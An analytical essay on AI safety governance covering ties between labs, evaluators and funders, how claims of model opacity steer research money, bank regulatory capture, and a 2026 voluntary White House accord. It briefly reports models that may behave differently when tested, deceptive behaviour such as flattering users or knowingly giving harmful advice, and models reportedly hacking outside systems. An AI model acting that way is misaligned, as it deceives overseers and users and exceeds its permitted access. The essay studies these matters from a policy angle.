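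The careers of a few prominent people show how closely the laboratories, evaluators and funders are connected. Paul Christiano led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The centre's testing team became METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Its head, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

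Evaluators who have helped build a language model probably know better where to look for faults. They may also have former colleagues at the company, hope to work there again, or share its view of which dangers matter. Kwak expects cultural capture under these conditions, though career moves alone do not prove it. A fair test would give the same model to evaluators from inside and outside the community that builds such models and compare what each group missed.

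The community's influence also depends on what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They find that researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Someone who studies biased hiring software is a safety researcher under the simple definition, but under the narrower one works in "AI ethics", a separate group that Ahmed and colleagues say people often set in opposition to AI safety.

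This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, but it centres on a different kind of hazard than Asilomar did. The biologists there considered laboratory accidents and set aside more distant and frightening possibilities, while AI safety researchers focus on the most frightening possibility. In both cases, the chosen hazard favours people with a particular technical training. Judging whether a model has a hidden aim requires skill in machine learning and access to the model, whereas the question of whether an employer should use it to dismiss people requires knowledge of labour law and the workplace.

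Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, looked for similar effects in the wider debate by reading 31 texts by influential technology commentators, most from the year after ChatGPT appeared. Thirteen were enthusiastic about AI, ten predicted catastrophe, five criticized both camps and three gave several views. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude that such writing often treats AI as an independent agent, which hides the people who develop it, and makes assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic decisions. They chose the texts by hand and did not study how legislators reacted, so their findings are evidence of which arguments are circulating but not of the effect those arguments have.

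Some of the field's separateness was deliberate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside the universities, which let them avoid academia's drawbacks but may have lost them some of its strengths. Such a community can move fast and study questions that a university department might think eccentric, but it may hear less from people who reject its starting assumptions.

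### Where the comparison with Asilomar fails

Grace wrote her history of Asilomar to find out whether it held lessons for preparing for AI, and in 2017 a group of AI researchers met at the same conference centre to draw up principles for their own field. In 2015 Grace noted one large difference: the leaders of the gene-splicing moratorium were among the most distinguished scientists in their subject, while AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI. That difference has since shrunk. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build a mechanism for a possible pause, according to August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*.

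The biggest remaining difference is money, though Asilomar was less free of commercial interests than its reputation suggests. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi shows that Berg knew of the plan. Stanford argued that a patent would help it ensure that others used the technique safely. Boyer's company, Genentech, opened in 1976. During the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that had grown out of Asilomar. Yi takes this as a sign that the controls were weak once researchers were close to a profitable product.

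But in 1975 the gene-splicing industry was still mostly a prospect. The scientists at Asilomar drew university salaries, and in a delay of some months they lost publications and credit for being first more than revenue. Frontier AI companies already sell the technology they are warning about, and August, who audits AI systems for a living, thinks no company or country can risk stopping first.

The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants from universities that ignored them. No public agency funds frontier models on a scale that would give it the same power over their developers. Even in biology, this method worked best in universities. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports the historian Robin Scheffler's finding that Asilomar's rules were made for academic science and that standards for the biotechnology industry came later.

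Outsiders could also check the biologists' claims more easily than they can check claims about frontier AI models. Gene splicing soon became cheap enough for laboratories all over the world, so a microbiologist who doubted Berg's committee could run the relevant experiment. Frontier models cost far more to train, and knowledge of how they behave is concentrated in a few companies. Unlike bacteria, the models may also act differently when they detect a test. The NIH could draw on evidence from many independent laboratories when it relaxed its rules, but a regulator that wanted to relax or tighten rules for frontier models today would have to get much of its evidence from the companies it regulates.

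## How opacity claims direct money

A claim that nobody understands AI can lead to research funding in four steps. Someone says there is a gap in knowledge, an organisation names a kind of research that could close it, funders decide to support that research, and the money goes to people who can get access to models and computing power. In the United States, public documents record the first three steps and the plans for the fourth.

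### From a sentence to a programme

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), claims that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they find it hard to predict what the model will do, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever else lives are at stake. The White House therefore proposed a research programme on interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within its operators' intentions) and adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attempts to make it fail). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, would lead the programme.

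Earlier that year, Amodei had described the same gap as a danger and wanted it closed before models became too powerful, but the Action Plan treats it mainly as an obstacle to using AI. Claims that AI is opaque can therefore attract money both from people who fear AI and from people who want soldiers to have it sooner.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for researchers to its programme of the same name, cites the Action Plan's recommendation and sets out the problems that universities should work on. These problems came partly from a workshop in January 2026, where eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies reached a consensus. DARPA names no universities among the participants.

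In June 2026 DARPA asked universities what they could contribute to its AI Forge programme. According to the request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), each project will last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, and DARPA expects to fund several a year. Universities had to let DARPA show their replies to representatives of any AI companies that join, and agree to share intellectual property with the other participants, preferably under open-source licences. DARPA received nearly 130 replies, according to the programme's web page, *AI Forge*. A nonprofit-run forum of companies, universities and officials will choose and fund the projects. DARPA tells companies that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI.

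The companies that make the poorly understood models have therefore helped define what researchers should find out about them, and can help choose who does the work. There is a practical case for this, because their engineers know which problems are hard and their models are the ones that most need explaining. The list of problems does not obviously favour the companies either. One is how to trace a failure through a long series of steps without seeing inside the model, and an investigator could use such a method on a company that refused to cooperate. But the developers and military customers at the workshop, like the people who set the agenda at Asilomar, mostly had a technical problem in common, and they were unlikely to ask whether the armed forces should use these models at all.

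### What the American budget pays for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models and is a partner in AI Forge. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), members of Congress noted that CAISI had received $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026. They asked for full funding of that work, including interpretability, to keep America's edge in AI.

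For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a July hearing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $28 million. The reasons in both documents have little to do with opacity. They include faster innovation, tests for threats to national security, and America's "technological and marketplace dominance". About $5 million of the increase would go to work that includes promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values".

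The same request would cut the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of computer science in American universities, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. That cut is about 300 times as large as CAISI's increase. NSF estimated that it would fund 7 percent of competitive proposals instead of 18 percent. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026. If it accepted one, academics would have much less public money that didn't involve an AI company as a partner, and would find it harder to turn down a programme like AI Forge.

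A larger total budget for an agency can mislead, because the extra money may not go to the agency's own work. Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a letter supporting NIST, which two dozen advocacy groups, academic institutions and AI companies signed. The group later welcomed a rise in NIST's budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. By Gates and Szakal's figures, $663 million of that $690 million increase was for projects that members of Congress had picked, including construction outside NIST. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell slightly.

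### Britain's institute and its partners

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is Britain's main public funder of this research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) quotes Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, calling alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". The institute's page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, warns that without progress future systems may operate "in ways we cannot fully understand or control".

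The fund began with £15 million and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications, so about one in thirteen succeeded. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Amazon's contribution included £5 million in cloud computing credits. The institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

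In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is meant to keep Britain at the forefront of "understanding AI capabilities and risks". Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the pledge in the context of security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The government may therefore be more interested in what a model might attack than in how its features work, even though the Treasury's wording sounds like a response to opacity.

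The same announcement included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value to provide, and scientists who build their methods around a particular model may keep paying for it when the credits run out.

### Philanthropists and company teams

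Philanthropists were paying for this work before most governments were. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy is the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's main backer. ARIA, a British public agency for high-risk research, had set aside much more, £59 million, for a single programme on AI safeguards.

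The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences justifies its grants with nearly the same argument as the White House. Its *AI Interpretability* describes advanced models as "black boxes" whose hidden reasoning makes any given output hard to validate. It then steers researchers towards studying deceptive behaviour in models, including flattering users and knowingly giving harmful advice.

Companies may well spend more than any of these funders. As VandeHei and Allen reported, every frontier developer now has a team studying its own models, but none of the leading developers appears to publish that team's budget. Company researchers also have access to the weights of the newest models, including unreleased models, and grants rarely buy that access.

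### Who has the people and the computers

In the 2000s, AI research took place mainly in universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how this changed in a 2023 study in *Science*. About 21 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, compared with almost 70 percent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author grew more slowly, from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Stanford's AI Index attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, while universities still produced the most highly cited research.

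The AI Now Institute cites the *Science* study in arguing that a few companies have shaped the field around their own strengths. When researchers measure progress by model size, the companies with the most data and computing power will lead. But the critics concede that scale did improve performance, so researchers had a scientific as well as a commercial reason to pursue it.

The US government agrees with the critics about the imbalance. According to the Action Plan, contracts for large-scale computing are "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics". The White House proposed a more flexible market for computing power, and partnerships that would give researchers access to companies' machines and models. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, said in a statement published by NSF that companies have the large models and computing power, while universities do foundational research and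 train talent.

Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion in tools and compute credits to a federal project that uses AI to speed up science. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, explains that companies contribute in the hope of future revenue.

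### How access shapes research

The kind of help a company gives outside researchers affects which questions they can answer. With credits, they can send a model prompts and record its answers, which lets them measure how often it flatters users. To find out why it does so, they need the weights or special access to its internal activity, and they may need the training data to learn where the tendency came from. Programmes that hand out credits therefore produce more studies of behaviour than of causes, even if nobody at the company tries to influence the results.

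Dependence can also make researchers cautious. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that some researchers feared a company would suspend their accounts or take legal action over safety testing. It described companies' own access programmes as a poor substitute, partly because a company can choose whom to admit. A doctoral student with three years of funding has good reason to avoid a project that one suspended account could end. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, perhaps because there is little record of studies that researchers decided not to do.

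Public bodies face a milder version of the problem, because a company finds it harder to refuse a national government than a student. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to prospective staff, and much of its value to the government depends on keeping that access.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can inspect its internals without asking the developer. Such models have become much better. The AI Security Institute reports on its home page that on cybersecurity tasks, two recent open models perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But large open models still need expensive computers, and an explanation of one may not apply to Claude or ChatGPT.

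### Small sums and uncertain causes

Defenders of the companies can point out that this funding is tiny next to the money spent on making AI more capable. Ten AI Forge projects at $3 million each would cost $30 million. In slides for a talk, Marge (2026) presented the programme as a way to draw on "$3T already spent", apparently on commercial AI. That is 100,000 times the cost of the ten projects. No large company would call its product incomprehensible just to attract grants of this size.

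That is a good reply to the charge that companies are after research money, but it doesn't answer the worry about influence. In a field this small, £27 million can determine what dozens of groups study for years. The companies also get benefits that don't appear in a budget, such as trained recruits, free research on their products, and officials who are used to working with them.

Defenders can add that successful interpretability would remove the opacity that the claim depends on. A company that wanted its models to stay mysterious would be unlikely to pay a team to explain them, or to give away tools as Google DeepMind did. But the work may never end, because each new model brings new things to explain. That wouldn't show that researchers want models to stay opaque, just as decades of unfinished cancer research don't show that oncologists want cancer to continue. A fairer test is whether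 funders cut back on methods that disappoint, as Google DeepMind did when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

No published study appears to show that opacity claims caused any of this funding. The link between the Action Plan and AI Forge is well documented, since DARPA cites the plan and adopted its three subjects. It is less clear why the White House wrote that passage. The Federation of American Scientists had called for more interpretability research and for agreements with AI companies, and Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* lists the passage among the parts that drew the most praise. Within days, a commentator in AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) quoted an Anthropic blog post about black boxes to support more federal involvement. Academics such as Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, make a similar case for better tools to measure AI safety.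 Opacity claims were clearly circulating among people who influence budgets, but so were fear of China, alarm about cyberattacks and general enthusiasm for AI.

The military's interest is also older than the current claims. DARPA ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 because soldiers and analysts would not rely on advice they could not question. Researchers could look for the source of the 2025 passage in the public comments that the White House collected and published before it wrote the plan. If the passage's three subjects and its reasoning first appear together in companies' comments, the companies probably had some influence. If they first appear together in earlier DARPA documents, the companies may have supplied little more than the wording.

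## Why regulators accept what they cannot follow: bank risk models and AI self-policing

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries let large banks use their own statistical models to work out how much capital they needed to cover losses. Outsiders found the models hard to follow, but the regulators approved them anyway. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) suggests one reason, which is that an official who admits to not understanding a model may look incompetent. In Callander's theory, legislators defer to experts because they know the limits of their own knowledge, whereas in Hakenes and Schnabel's theory officials defer to hide those limits.

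### How a weak bank escapes regulation

Hakenes and Schnabel's model has two players, a bank and a regulator deciding whether to tighten the bank's rules. The bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. In their running example, half of all banks are good. A good bank has a 20 percent chance of getting into financial distress, and a bad one has an 80 percent chance. Tighter rules cost society 4.4 units, partly because banks lend less, while a crisis under loose rules costs 10. The regulator should therefore tighten the rules unless the bank is at least 60 percent likely to be good. At 60 percent, the chance of distress is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the expected cost of a crisis is 4.4, the same as the cost of tighter rules.

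The bank wants to avoid tighter rules, so it looks for an argument against them. Hakenes and Schnabel treat this search as drawing balls from an urn. A green ball is evidence that the bank is safe, such as a favourable study or stress test, and a red ball is evidence that it isn't. Green balls make up 80 percent of a good bank's urn and 20 percent of a bad bank's. Each draw costs money, but the bank can put back any ball it dislikes, and the regulator sees only the one the bank chooses to show. The regulator can still learn something from a green ball, because a bad bank has to search longer to find one and is more likely to give up.

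Arguments also differ in complexity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each player understands only those up to a certain level. The bank's level is 0.7. Half of the regulators understand everything, and the other half understand nothing above 0.5. A skilled regulator rejects arguments that are too simple. This leaves fewer acceptable arguments to find, so the search is harder and more bad banks give up.

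The bank can exploit arguments between 0.5 and 0.7, which it understands and a less skilled regulator doesn't. If it draws a red ball in this range, it can present evidence of its weakness as evidence of strength. A skilled regulator will notice and tighten the rules. A less skilled one can see that the argument is complex, but not whether it shows strength or weakness. Admitting this would reveal the regulator's lack of skill, because a skilled official would have either accepted the argument or refuted it. Since the regulator's future salary depends on seeming skilled, the less skilled regulator doesn't tighten the rules.

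The table below illustrates Hakenes and Schnabel's formulas with 100 banks, 50 good and 50 bad, at three levels of bank sophistication.

| Banks' level | Bad banks that a skilled regulator lets off | Bad banks that a less skilled regulator lets off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 50 |

Both kinds of regulator let off nearly all the good banks. A skilled regulator also lets off 33 bad ones, because a group of 50 good banks and 33 bad ones is about 60 percent good, just enough to justify letting them all off. When banks understand no more than the less skilled regulator, both regulators do equally well. When the banks' understanding reaches 0.9, the less skilled regulator would do no worse by ignoring their arguments and letting every bank off.

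The same formulas explain why bluffing benefits a regulator. Suppose the banks' level is 0.7 and observers initially give a regulator a 50 percent chance of being skilled. Admitting to not following an argument lowers that chance to zero. Letting the bank off lowers it only to 48 percent if the bank stays healthy and to 43 percent if the bank gets into distress. Skilled regulators also let off some banks that later fail, so one failure does little harm to a regulator's reputation.

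Hakenes and Schnabel also find that if reputation didn't matter, the less skilled regulator would ask for simpler arguments and make decisions as good as the skilled one's. In the model, the damage therefore comes from hiding ignorance rather than from ignorance itself. This result assumes that simple arguments are as informative as complex ones, which may not hold for a real bank, or for an AI model that behaves differently during tests.

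### Capture without a bribe

The regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's model wants to make the right decision and lets a bad bank through only to protect its own reputation. Hakenes and Schnabel deliberately leave out money, job offers, friendships and legal intimidation, though they quote the economist Gylfi Zoega, who describes two lawyers from the regulator arriving at a bank to find 19 lawyers waiting for them. If the two do really well, he says, the bank offers them a job.

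James Kwak's cultural capture also works without bribes. Kwak thinks regulators are more open to arguments from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual status, and people they know. A regulator influenced this way sincerely agrees with the bank, whereas the one in Hakenes and Schnabel's model has private doubts. The economist John Kay adds in *The Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture* that once rules become complicated enough, only the firms' compliance staff and the agency's employees understand them. The two groups come to share a vocabulary and then a view of the world, even if everyone is honest. They criticise small administrative failings and defer to senior management on the decisions that matter.

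Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, describes a third route, in which regulators depend on the industry because nobody else has the information they need, though they may neither admire the bankers nor fear embarrassment. Weber distinguishes complex systems from complicated ones. An engineer can understand a complicated machine by studying its parts, but the parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody can predict by studying each one separately. More study would therefore not close the gap between what financial regulators know and what their legal duties require them to know. They can rely on the banks for information, which Weber calls complexity capture, or write ever more detailed rules that may be arbitrary.

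An agency's internal records could help distinguish these explanations. If officials were bluffing, their private notes would show confusion about models they went on to approve. If they were culturally captured, they would have written confident notes in the industry's own language. Under complexity capture, they would have requested independent data that nobody could supply. The three explanations also differ under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent. A bank that passes off a red ball as green intends to mislead, so it could meet that requirement. Complexity capture can occur when a bank sincerely believes in its model, and their definition would exclude that case.

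### What banks did with their own risk models

Capital is the money a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders do. In 1988, an international committee of central banks and regulators agreed on the first common minimum, known as Basel I. A bank had to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight. A €1 million loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent, so it required €80,000 of capital whether the company was healthy or close to failing. The rule was easy to check, but it gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who would pay more interest.

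A 1996 amendment let banks use their own statistical models to estimate trading losses. Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, extended this to ordinary loans. With a regulator's approval, a bank could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and use the estimate in a formula that set the risk weight. If the weight on the €1 million loan was 25 percent, the bank needed only €20,000 of capital and could make four such loans with the capital it had previously needed for one.

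Hakenes and Schnabel accept that the banks were partly right to complain that the old rules lagged behind their own risk management. But under the new rules, some banks reduced their capital to as little as 2 percent of their total assets, so a 2 percent fall in the value of those assets would have wiped it out. Martin Hellwig, the economist who coined the phrase "regulatory capture by sophistication", thinks the regulators were so impressed by the new techniques that they lost sight of the conflict between bank managers' interests and the public's.

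The best evidence of how banks used this freedom comes from Germany. Banks there moved their loans to the new system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, could compare loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's own estimates with loans still under fixed weights. Default rates in the first group were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated. These loans also defaulted more often than those under fixed weights, yet they had lower risk weights and so required less capital.

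The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the figures they gave the regulator. A recession could make honest forecasts look too optimistic, but it would not explain why the banks charged more for loans they reported as less risky. Large banks, which were the ones that adopted the models, gained the most and took lending business from smaller banks that kept the fixed weights.

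This is strong evidence that banks took advantage of rules that relied on their own calculations. It is weaker evidence for Hakenes and Schnabel's explanation of why regulators accepted those calculations, because the study measured loans and not officials' motives. The German supervisors may have been bluffing, but they may also have believed in the models, lacked the staff to check them, or wanted German banks to compete with foreign ones. Hakenes and Schnabel say only that regulators may well have been unwilling to admit how far behind they were.

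### The model that halved JPMorgan's risk

In January 2012 a JPMorgan trading unit exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new model, and its measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the trades were no safer. The unit kept adding to its positions, and by the end of the year it had lost about $6.2 billion.

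The bank's inquiry found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied figures by hand from one to the next. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when its designer had meant to use their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved an estimate of how much prices moved and made the portfolio look safer. A US Senate subcommittee found that the bank's main federal regulator had been notified of the broken limit and the new model but did not follow up at the time.

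Mathematical difficulty explains little of this. A careful accountant could have found the mistake in the spreadsheet. Even someone who knew nothing about value at risk could have asked why the figure had halved in a few days while the portfolio kept growing. It would fit Kwak's account if the regulator's staff didn't ask because they assumed a sophisticated bank knew what it was doing. But they may have been busy with the bank's many other reports, and the unit was not an obvious source of danger.

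### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

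1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and stop them from getting into other people's computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

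The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties and no penalties for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that companies would behave because they had so much to lose if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law eventually.

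Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

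JPMorgan had a version of all four layers in 2012: risk managers, a group that reviewed new models, an outside auditor and a board committee on risk. It also had a federal regulator with legal powers. The review group still approved the faulty model. This suggests that controls are not enough if the people who run them can't or won't stop a profitable part of the business. It doesn't show that the layers are worthless, because nobody counts the disasters that such controls prevent.

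That week's evidence on self-policing was mixed. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as a company that polices itself should. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, employees understood the danger well enough to warn about it, and the problem was that their superiors had the power to ignore them.

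### What happened in Congress

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Republican Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep trying but did not expect Congress to return until after the November elections.

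Other proposals had also stalled. Earlier in September, the Republican John Kennedy tried and failed to pass an AI Emergency Button Act by the same procedure, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the draft would also override the states' AI laws.

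Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the talks had stalled by the end of September. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections.

By early December neither Warner's bill nor any of its rivals had become law, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI leaders beg* that there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement". Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee set out a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. Members were already discussing what the next Congress might do when it meets in January 2027.

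### Is self-policing a form of capture?

Critics of the accord think it leaves the public dependent on the companies' goodwill. In the Associated Press story that NPR carried, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. If the companies caused this dependence, it would be corrosive capture, the kind that leaves rules weaker than the public interest requires.

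Carpenter and Moss would first ask for an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn. Carpenter suggests reading it from statutes, but that doesn't help much here because Congress has passed no law setting safety standards for frontier models. Opinion polls offer some guidance. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent do not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But people who want guardrails may disagree about which ones, and a popular rule can still do harm. A critic could instead propose that nobody should release a dangerous product without an independent check that has legal force. Evidence that compulsory checks prevented no more accidents than voluntary ones would count against this proposal.

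The critics would then have to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and they have a fair case. *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report published by KQED, concluded that the United States was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. It reported that founders and investors at a San Francisco technology festival were delighted with the White House's position.

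The hardest claim to prove is that the industry caused the shift. The companies did help write their own terms, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the leaders had drafted a list of principles. But Trump opposed regulation before the accord. In December 2025 he signed an executive order to curb the states' power to regulate AI, and a few hours before the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. He might well have refused to regulate even if no company had promised anything in return.

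The companies also want different things, so it is misleading to treat them as having one intention. Two months after the accord, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments and audits, and for government authority to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. It would be odd to accuse these companies of capturing the government to avoid the rules they were asking for, unless their lobbyists were privately opposing those rules. Companies and investors that welcomed the lack of regulation are more plausible suspects, and the place to look for proof would be their lobbying records and messages to officials.

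### Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan

Sacks makes the opposite accusation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also says these checks would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use.

Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If complying with a rule costs every company $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion and 20 percent from one that brings in $50 million. Kay observes that size helps banks little in serving customers but a lot in lobbying and compliance. Citibank reportedly employed around 30,000 people in compliance, which few newcomers could match. The German study found that large banks gained from complex rules at small banks' expense.

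Kay's history of American airlines supports Sacks's worry even better, because the regulation began with a real need for safety. Regulators reasoned that airlines needed enough money to maintain their planes properly. The companies then argued that they could resist skimping on safety only if they were protected from ruinous competition. The government limited new routes and controlled fares, and by the 1950s a rule even defined a sandwich, to keep airlines from attracting passengers with better food. New companies mostly stopped entering the business.

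AI companies now make a similar argument, that competition forces them to move too fast. Amodei's plan would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The delay could give testers time to find a dangerous fault. It could also protect the leading company from a rival that was catching up, depending on who has to wait and for how long.

From the late 1970s the United States removed the controls on airline fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Well-known airlines disappeared, newcomers such as Southwest grew, and flying today is, in Kay's words, "remarkably safe". This history therefore does not show that safety rules are a mistake. Amodei's comparison is with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, not the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes. Legislators can use this distinction to examine his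 plan clause by clause. A compulsory test that any company can pass looks like aircraft certification, while a cap on the number of developers, or a pace that the leading companies agree among themselves, would look more like control of fares and routes.

Sacks's charge fares poorly under Carpenter and Moss's test. He can offer an account of the public interest, which is that many companies should be able to build and sell AI. But Congress has not adopted the plan, so policy has not shifted, and Sacks has at most described an attempt at capture. He would also need evidence that Amodei intends to exclude competitors, and the size threshold in Amodei's earlier testing proposal suggests that he does not. It would exempt most of the small models that Sacks mentions, provided that a business that adapts a large model doesn't count as its developer.

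An exemption for small models would leave some risks unregulated. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Legislators may have to choose between a rule that covers more of the danger and one that burdens fewer small companies. Choosing the broader rule would not in itself be regulatory capture, even if Anthropic profited from it.

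Among German banks, sophisticated rules favoured large firms, as Sacks would predict, and firms that assessed their own risks understated them, as the accord's critics would predict. Both effects came from the same rule, so a badly designed AI law could be expensive for small companies and lenient towards large ones.

### Where political will matters more than opacity

In autumn 2026, politicians mostly gave reasons other than opacity for not regulating AI. If opacity were the main obstacle, they would presumably have said that they did not know what to require or how to check it. Trump spoke instead of economic growth and of a race with China in which there would be no second place. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators differed over how far a law should go. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*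 (2026) noted that agreement was still hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation. The November elections also left little time.

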